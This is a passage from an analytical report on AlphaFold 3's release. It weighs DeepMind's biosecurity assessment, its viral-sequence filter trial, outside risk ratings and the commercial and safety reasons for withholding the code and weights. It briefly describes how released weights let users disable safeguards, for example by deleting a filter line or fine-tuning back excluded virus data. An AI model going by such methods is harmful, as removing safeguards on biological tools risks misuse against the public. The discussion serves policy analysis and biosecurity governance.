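- the questions DeepMind asked them
- any disagreement, or how DeepMind responded to it
- a description or results of any test of AlphaFold 3 on a task relevant to misuse
- the level at which uplift would become "material"
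- the names of the other prediction tools used in the comparison
- the ethics and safety assessment itself.

The most important gap is the absence of test results. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* distinguishes a risk assessment, which can consist of analysis or consultation with biosecurity experts, from an evaluation, which tests whether a model can perform a worrying task. DeepMind described an assessment but reported no evaluations, though it may have run some, perhaps as part of its comparison with other tools.

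Even so, AlphaFold 3's developers were unusual in publishing any account of their reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, examined 1,196 biology-related models released since about September 2024. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% reported an evaluation. Large general-purpose language models accounted for 60% of those with an assessment, leaving about a dozen others. AlphaFold 3 came out too early to be included in that count.

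Peppin and colleagues found similar weaknesses in wider research on AI and biological risk. In December 2024 they concluded that existing tools did not appear to pose an immediate risk, which supports DeepMind's view, but they criticised the available studies for immature methods and limited transparency. They also called for explicit baselines, whereas DeepMind named a general type of baseline without publishing the comparison.

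### How much could safely be public

DeepMind had some good reasons for discretion. A detailed report on which dangerous tasks a model performs well could help someone misuse it. Experts who work in national security may be able to speak only in confidence, and others may be more candid if they aren't named.

Independent researchers also withhold information for biosecurity reasons. Epoch AI removes details of safeguards from its public database and considers requests for access. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) does not name high-capability tools because listing them alongside gaps in regulation could help people misuse them.

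But most of what DeepMind left out was not sensitive in this way. It could have said how many experts considered AlphaFold 3, whether any opposed the release, and what it meant by "material" without describing a dangerous capability. It could also have named the rival structure-prediction tools, which were already public, so that scientists could judge whether the comparison was fair.

A government body could check work involving sensitive material in private. In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should evaluate advanced biological models and impose safety measures if necessary. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), a commentary in *Nature*, urged governments to determine what adequate testing should involve. DeepMind said it was engaging with the UK's AI Safety Institute on biosecurity, but did not say that the institute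 had tested AlphaFold 3 or seen the assessment.

There are therefore strong reasons to withhold detailed test results and some experts' identities, but little reason to withhold basic facts about the process, which would have made the conclusion much easier to evaluate.

### The trial of blocking viral sequences

DeepMind also used AlphaFold Server to test a safeguard that blocked predictions for a small number of viral protein sequences. Griffin and colleagues presented this as an experiment that could inform protections for more powerful future models, and did not suggest that AlphaFold 3 needed it to be safe.

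They compared the idea with the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on customers' orders, although those companies supply physical material and AlphaFold Server supplies predictions. In both cases, the difficulty is to block requests that raise concern without obstructing legitimate research.

False alarms are a particular problem because harmful requests are probably very rare. Suppose that ten jobs in a million come from someone with bad intentions. A filter that catches all ten but also blocks one in every 2,000 legitimate jobs would wrongly stop about 500. Many of these could come from researchers who study viral proteins to develop vaccines or antiviral drugs. DeepMind said it would take steps to minimise such errors and invited feedback.

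The block appears to have continued well beyond the launch, since it is still in EMBL-EBI's later guide. Few jobs on the server fail for any reason, so the block affects at most a tiny share of submissions. That could mean the filter is well targeted or that the list is short.

Griffin and colleagues hoped to "share lessons" from the trial, but DeepMind does not appear to have published any results by late 2026. Useful results would include how many jobs the filter stopped, how many of those were legitimate, and whether DeepMind changed its approach after feedback. The company could publish these totals without identifying the sequences or explaining how the filter works. Without published results, other developers have learned little from the trial.

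It is also unclear how well such filters can work. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025), a preprint, argues that whether a protein is harmful depends on many biological factors, most of which nobody can infer from its sequence alone. Screening may still be useful, but this limitation is a reason to want evidence of how a particular system performs.

### Independent ratings

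The most relevant outside assessment is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced in 2025. It contains no public rating for AlphaFold 3.

According to Zakaria, the researchers found 1,131 tools through literature searches and expert suggestions, and identified 367 with potentially advanced capabilities. From these they chose 57 to cover a range of tasks and designs, then scored each on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability.

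RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, indicating high concern, and another 15 Amber, meaning they warranted case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

As Manlangit and colleagues point out, the index does not name the 57 tools, so AlphaFold 3 may have received any of the three ratings or may not have been scored. The index's eight categories do not show whether it was included. None covers structure prediction alone, but Epoch AI's adapted version of the protein-engineering category includes tools that predict protein structures.

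The index also shows that an assessor can publish its method, categories and overall scores while keeping sensitive names private. DeepMind could have done something similar with its own assessment.

Another widely reported set of figures probably comes from the same index and so is not separate evidence. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, says that 23% of leading biological tools have high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those are open source. These percentages match 13 of 57 tools and eight of those 13.

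In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, their 2025 review for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atanasov found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biology models had any safeguards. They listed AlphaFold 3 among the highly capable models that tended to have more. This reflects well on DeepMind's precautions, but it does not measure how dangerous the model is or how well the precautions work.

Other evidence concerns biological tools in general or specific abilities of AlphaFold 3. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a summary of a US National Academies report, says that AI models have limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. The preprint on resilient biosecurity reports that AlphaFold 3 missed many known interactions between viral and human proteins. Such failures make the model less useful to an attacker but also weaken DeepMind's claim that it will help with pandemic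 preparedness.

A newer concern is that AI agents could combine several tools. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), that he expects scientists to send questions to agents, which will then run a set of specialised biological tools. That could reduce the expertise a user needs, which was one of the barriers Griffin and colleagues relied on in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that tools used together may have capabilities that tests of each one alone would miss. The forum focuses mainly on tools that contribute to design and engineering, and less on many purely analytical ones.

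DeepMind had anticipated part of this problem. Its 2024 document listed assessing "suites of biotechnologies", instead of individual ones, as possible future work.

### The July 2026 statement

On 16 July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs set out a broader programme in *Our approach to bioresilience*. They described more than 15 partnerships formed over the previous year with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups. They also planned to adapt SynthID, Google's system for marking AI-generated content, to help DNA-synthesis companies recognise risky AI-generated sequences more easily.

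The statement explains DeepMind's safety process more clearly than the 2024 document did. For models "like Gemini", Google's general-purpose AI system, DeepMind models potential threats, evaluates the model, adds protections and monitors use. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026) reports that DeepMind's accompanying update also addresses pairing such models with specialised biology models.

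Helen King, DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, told Axios that the company would not launch a model that reached a critical capability level without appropriate protections (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). She said its evaluations showed that no model had reached that level. The 2024 AlphaFold 3 document stated no such condition for holding back a release. Axios also reported that Google's framework treats access for trusted partners as a low-risk restricted release, separate from public deployment. The AlphaFold 3 document did not make this distinction.

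The July statement mentions AlphaFold only for its scientific benefits. It contains no results from the server trial, no further details of the 2024 assessment, and no indication of whether a specialised structure-prediction model would now go through the same four steps as Gemini.

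## The reasons given for withholding code and weights

Google DeepMind's one public reason for restricting access to AlphaFold 3 was to protect Isomorphic Labs' drug business. That explains why it kept the model from rival drug companies, but not from academics, who could have used the code and weights under a non-commercial licence. Others raised biosecurity as a possible reason, and the companies promoted the server as a way to reach more scientists, but neither is a strong justification for the decision.

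### What the companies said

DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave the clearest explanation in a launch interview with the Nature reporter Ewen Callaway, which The Decoder quoted on 9 May 2024. Kohli said DeepMind had to balance making the model accessible and useful to scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

Google DeepMind's launch announcement of 8 May gave no reason for withholding the code. It presented the free server and Isomorphic's drug work as two separate benefits of the model. A passage on responsible sharing of AlphaFold 3 described consultations about risk but did not connect them to the missing code.

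In a post on 13 May, Kohli promised an academic release but did not mention again the reasons for withholding the code and weights. GEN attributed the promise to both Kohli and Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's chief AI officer. When GEN asked DeepMind for further comment, the company pointed to the server's FAQ.

In July, Google presented the server as the alternative to a database of predictions, which would have been impossibly large. That does not explain why scientists couldn't have the code as well.

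DeepMind talked about the benefits of the release when it came in November. IndiaAI (2024) quoted John Jumper as "very excited to see what people do with this". Nature's news report, excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, described the company's original position as a balance between research access and commercial interests. This was still the only reason reporters attributed to DeepMind.

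### Isomorphic's commercial interest

Kohli's remark was a single sentence. As a full argument for withholding the code and weights, it needs three premises:

1. Isomorphic's business depends on AlphaFold 3.
2. Releasing the code and weights would help its competitors.
3. The server meets most scientific needs, so science loses little.

There is good evidence that Isomorphic Labs relied on the model. In its launch post, the company said its scientists used AlphaFold 3 every day and predicted in seconds what could take months or years to find by experiment. As an example, it described giving the model only the sequence of TIM-3, a possible target for cancer immunotherapy, and the formulas of three small molecules. AlphaFold 3 found the pocket where an outside team had shown the molecules bind, and placed them almost exactly as in the experimental structures, which were not in its training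 data. Academics could not run this kind of prediction on the server.

Isomorphic also had a lot of money at stake. In January 2024 it announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth nearly $3 billion in total, according to Drug Discovery and Development (2024). Headline figures for such deals usually include payments that depend on later success, so losing its technical advantage could have been expensive. But AlphaFold 3 was only part of what Isomorphic had to offer. In its launch post, the company called structure prediction "just a part of the picture" and said it combined the model with other proprietary ones. It also referred to "our frontier version of AlphaFold 3", which may mean it already had something better than the public version.

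An unrestricted release would have let competitors run the model on their own drug candidates the same day, without spending anything on training. But DeepMind had already helped them substantially by publishing the pseudocode, and Chai Discovery had a model of similar accuracy by September. Withholding the code and weights therefore gave DeepMind a lead of roughly four months over a well-funded competitor.

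DeepMind could have protected much of that lead with an academic licence, which would have let university chemists test new compounds but forbidden drug companies to do the same. A licence is harder to enforce than restrictions on a server, where the developer sees every request and can close accounts. Someone could pass the weights from a university to a company, which might use them without leaving a trace. But large drug companies have strong legal reasons to avoid unlicensed software, and investors in a start-up may ask where its technology came from. Isomorphic's most important rivals were therefore among the organisations most likely to comply with a licence.

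A licence also cannot stop competitors from benefiting indirectly, because academics who have the weights may publish improvements that competitors can read and copy. This disadvantages Isomorphic, but published improvements are also one of the main scientific benefits of releasing a model.

The claim that the server met most scientific needs is true for biologists who wanted a few predictions of common molecules, but not for methods researchers or anyone studying a compound that was not on the server's list. Many of these people, such as the Hamburg team studying plant poisons in milkweed bugs, did not compete with Isomorphic.

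Later events suggest that Isomorphic could tolerate an academic release. On 17 November 2026, two years after academics gained access to the weights, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding. By then its main asset was IsoDDE, the newer system it had kept private. In February, Isomorphic Labs (2026) had reported that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of predicting how proteins bind small molecules.

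The funding shows that a company can give academics one model, keep its successor private and still attract a great deal of money. It does not show that secrecy was worthless, because investors were backing a system that outsiders did not have. It also does not show how much an academic release in May 2024 would have hurt the company. The successor, IsoDDE, may not keep its lead. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, told Callaway (2026) that he did not think proprietary data had been essential to IsoDDE's performance, and called the system a baseline for others "to match — but also to pass".

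The best defence of the companies is that they had paid for the model and owed nobody a copy. Even Johnson, who wanted the code released, found it understandable that DeepMind should decide how to release its own software. The company may also have been under pressure to earn more from this research. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* says that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold widely available for free reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Scientists also lose if giving everything away makes a company less willing to fund the next model.

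A short delay was also a reasonable commercial precaution. DeepMind could loosen the server's restrictions later, but it could not take back the weights once it had released them. Isomorphic had signed its two big partnerships only four months earlier and may have wanted time to see how valuable the model was. These reasons support a temporary head start, which DeepMind could have announced on launch day.

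### Biosecurity

A biosecurity argument for withholding the weights would go like this:

1. A developer cannot recall published weights or filter what people do with them.
2. AlphaFold 3's weights would add a material risk.
3. Keeping the model on a server would reduce that risk enough to justify the cost to science.

DeepMind does not appear to have publicly cited biosecurity as a reason for withholding the code and weights. Skipper's remarks to Retraction Watch about biosecurity concerned Nature's decisions, not DeepMind's. Some launch coverage may also have encouraged readers to connect biosecurity with the withholding. Under the heading "Bioweapons worries", Kahn described DeepMind's consultation with experts and then noted that the companies were withholding the model and its code. He quoted no one who gave bioweapons concerns as the reason.

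Specialists largely accept that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) points out that users can then remove any safeguards and circulate the altered version. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter users could disable by deleting one line of code. A developer who hosts the model instead can filter requests, monitor for misuse and cut off individual users.

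Leaving dangerous material out of the training data does not fully solve the problem. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how other researchers partly undid the exclusion by training the model further on such viruses, though the ability it gained was modest.

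The argument for withholding the weights rests on the claim that they add material risk, but DeepMind told the public that, by its own assessment, AlphaFold 3 added none. These positions are inconsistent unless the assessment applied only to the restricted server, and DeepMind did not say that it did.

Outside specialists were less confident than DeepMind that structure prediction is harmless. Moulange and colleagues counted protein-folding tools such as AlphaFold 2 among the "biological design tools" that concerned them. They argued that accurate predictions reduce the laboratory testing needed to develop a biological agent, whether a vaccine or a pathogen. But they knew of no recorded attempt to misuse such tools, and they did not assess AlphaFold 3, which came out later.

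The server may also have offered limited protection. Anyone with a Google account could use it, and its filter covered only a small number of viral sequences. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced, technically skilled groups, such as state weapons programmes. Those groups were also the most able to rebuild the model from the pseudocode. Less capable groups would have found that harder, but they would also have struggled more with the laboratory work.

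The fixed ligand list may have had some safety value. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of potential ones. A server that accepts only common biological molecules cannot predict how new poisons bind to proteins. But a list designed for safety could have included approved drugs and most ordinary research compounds. The actual list excluded almost everything a drug company would want to test, which fits Kohli's explanation much better.

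#### Precaution and testing safeguards

The strongest reply is that DeepMind's assessment could have been wrong. Releasing weights is irreversible, so a cautious developer might wait even if it thinks a serious problem is unlikely. How much waiting helps depends on the chance of finding the mistake in time:

expected benefit of waiting = chance the assessment is wrong × chance that waiting reveals this × harm avoided

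Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assessment missed a serious danger, and a 10% chance that six months of server use would reveal it. Waiting would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the harm, and would be worthwhile if the harm were more than 1,000 times as large as the loss to science. These figures are invented, but a severe pandemic could be that harmful.

In the calculation, this benefit of waiting depends on the chance of discovering a mistake, which may be close to zero if the developer runs no new tests. DeepMind monitored use of the server, but it does not appear to have published any new safety findings before it released the weights in November.

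A hosted model also lets its developer test safeguards on real users. DeepMind did this when it blocked some viral sequences, and the trial could help the developers of more dangerous models. But the company could have run the trial while also giving academics the weights. Some users would have avoided the filter by running the model themselves, but DeepMind could still have measured how often the filter blocked legitimate jobs on the server. DeepMind needed to keep the weights private only if the filter was meant to prevent harm from AlphaFold 3 itself, but it presented the filter as an experiment for future models.

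### Reaching scientists without hardware or programming skills

The access argument appeared most prominently in the companies' publicity. Google DeepMind said the server would help researchers regardless of their computing resources or expertise in machine learning. To justify withholding the code as well, the argument has to go further than the companies took it:

1. Many biologists lack the hardware or programming skills to run AlphaFold 3 themselves.
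2. A free server lets them use it anyway.
3. Releasing the code and weights would make that server worse or prevent DeepMind from offering it.

The case for the server itself is strong. Lindsay Willmore of DeepMind compared it to Google Maps, which people can use without knowing how to build it. The server was heavily used from the start, which suggests that it met a demand.

DeepMind could run a server and release the code too, as it has done since November 2024. In 2025 the companies added a third way to use AlphaFold 3, offering it for non-commercial use through Google Cloud, NBC Philadelphia reported. Cloud computing helps researchers who have the skills to run the model but not the hardware.

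Releasing code can help even people who cannot program, because others can use it to set up servers, as outside groups did with AlphaFold 2's code. If DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3's code and weights in May, universities could have built similar services that accepted other ligands or had higher limits.

The argument is more persuasive when based on staff time. Code that works inside Google may need cleaning up, documentation and testing before outsiders can run it. If DeepMind's engineers could finish only the code or a website by May, the website was a sensible choice because more biologists could use it immediately. That justifies releasing the code a few months later, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind didn't say on 8 May that the code was coming, or why a DeepMind contact was still saying on 13 May that there were no plans to release it.

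### What the promise suggests about the reasons

Kohli promised an academic release five days after the launch. In that time, scientists had criticized the restrictions, including in the open letter, but nothing public had changed about the model's risks or Isomorphic's business. The timing suggests that the criticism influenced the decision to promise a release, although DeepMind may have been discussing one internally before the launch.

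The promise partly fits a commercial motive, because it covered only academic use and so still kept the weights from drug companies. But it also shows that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic did not consider academic access too damaging. Jaderberg's involvement supports this, since the restrictions were supposed to protect Isomorphic's interests.

Isomorphic may have needed a six-month head start. If it expected to have a better internal model by November, sharing AlphaFold 3 then would have done it less commercial harm. Alternatively, the commercial risk from academics may always have been small, and DeepMind withheld the model from them because it had little reason to share it until they complained. The public record does not show which explanation is right, but in either case the companies had limited interest in keeping the model from academics.

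Kohli's post promised to release the weights by a deadline and mentioned no safety condition, which fits poorly with a biosecurity motive. If DeepMind had been withholding the weights because they were dangerous, it would have had reason to make their release depend on further tests or better safeguards.

### AlphaMissense

DeepMind had also withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, its model for studying genetic diseases, when it released the source code in September 2023, eight months before AlphaFold 3. According to Johnson, the AlphaMissense paper said that DeepMind had held back parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Johnson also cites an MIT Technology Review report that DeepMind's responsible AI team and an unnamed outside biosafety expert had assessed the decision.

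| | AlphaMissense, September 2023 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Released | Withheld | Released for non-commercial use |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld | Available to academics on application |
| Reason for what was withheld | Preventing unsafe uses | Protecting Isomorphic's drug discovery | No new reason |

The AlphaMissense release shows that DeepMind could cite safety as a reason for withholding parts of a model, and that it could release code without weights. Johnson compared that release to giving someone a cake recipe instead of a finished cake. Outsiders could study the program and train their own version, but they could not run DeepMind's model immediately.

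The same arrangement would have helped scientists in May 2024, because teams such as Ligo would have had to guess less where the pseudocode was wrong or incomplete. But academics still could not have tested the accuracy claims on new drugs, because that required the original weights.

Releasing code without weights makes more sense as a safety measure than as a commercial one, because it slows down everyone who wants a working model, but a rich competitor can pay to train one. An academic licence makes more sense as a commercial measure, because it gives thousands of researchers a working model but forbids companies to use it. DeepMind chose an academic licence for AlphaFold 3 in November, which is further evidence that its main concern was commercial.

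### When specialists think withholding weights is justified

Biosecurity specialists increasingly discuss tiered access, in which a developer gives more people access to a safe model than to a dangerous one. Chan and colleagues describe options ranging from public weights to access for vetted researchers to a model that runs only on the developer's computers. They call access control the most important safeguard for biological models, because monitoring and screening work only while the developer controls the model.

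Chan and colleagues do not recommend the strictest option for every tool. They place tools for protein design and structure in a moderate risk tier, below automated laboratory experiments and tools that could help someone evade DNA-synthesis screening. The rating can rise if a user combines a model with access to DNA synthesis or with an AI system that acts autonomously. They offer the tiers as a rough guide for policy, not a validated scoring system.

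Their table gives only weak support for withholding AlphaFold 3's weights. Their safeguard for the protein category is output screening, which a developer can enforce only on a hosted model, so a strict reading supports keeping AlphaFold 3 on a server. But the misuse they describe for that category is generating proteins with new functions, which AlphaFold 3 does not do by itself.

Moulange and colleagues suggest that developers test for dangerous capabilities, consider restricting access if they find any, and wait to publish weights until an assessment or test has found them safe enough. Sandbrink argues that developers and policymakers need evidence to judge when the risks of open release outweigh the benefits.

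On this approach, the case for withholding weights is strongest when tests reveal a dangerous capability that people cannot easily get elsewhere and the hosted version has safeguards that work. AlphaFold 3 did not clearly meet these conditions. DeepMind reported no dangerous capability. Outsiders had no equally accurate model in May but had one by September. The server's main safeguard against misuse was a small experimental filter. Unless DeepMind had unpublished evidence, biosecurity did not justify keeping the weights from academics.

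AlphaFold Server checked very little about its users and gave them all the same restricted version, whereas a tiered-access system checks who people are and gives trusted researchers more freedom. A respected virologist with a secure laboratory could therefore do no more on the server than an anonymous hobbyist. The November application process came closer to tiered access, but its published conditions focused on whether applicants were non-commercial.

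Tiered access also has drawbacks. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* reports concerns that badly designed safeguards could slow research, especially in poorly funded laboratories that rely on open-source software to study disease. Hosting is expensive too. Google could afford to run a server, but many university groups could not afford one for their own models, and Moulange and colleagues suggest that governments help smaller developers pay.

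### Four questions about the justification

Scientists could reasonably expect DeepMind to explain the restrictions on AlphaFold 3. The company had no general duty to give the model away, but it had published a scientific paper about it and encouraged scientists to build their research around it. A good explanation would state a reason, support it with evidence, compare alternatives and say when the restrictions would end.

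| Question | At launch | After the promise of 13 May |
|---|---|---|
| Did DeepMind state a reason? | Yes, but only in an interview | Yes, the same one |
| Did it give evidence? | Very little | Nothing new |
| Did it compare alternatives? | No | No, though it chose one |
| Did it set an end date? | No | Yes for academics, within six months |

Kohli's reason was honest and clear, but DeepMind should have included it in the announcement. Anyone who read only the announcement would have learned that the server was free and easy to use, but not why they could not have the code.

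The companies showed that Isomorphic used the model, which is some evidence that it had commercial value, but they did not show that academic access would reduce that value. They could have done so without revealing business secrets, for example by explaining in general terms how weights might leak from universities to competitors.

DeepMind also did not publicly explain why it chose this server over an academic licence, a release of the code without weights, or a server with more ligands for approved researchers. Its later promise of an academic release implied that an academic licence was workable, but the company never said why it had not offered one on 8 May.

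The end date was the only real improvement. Johnson objected that a post on X was not binding and its details were vague. That was fair at the time, but DeepMind kept the promise. Drug companies were given no end date and still could not use the weights in 2026. Excluding them is easier to defend, because they are the competitors Kohli's reason was about.
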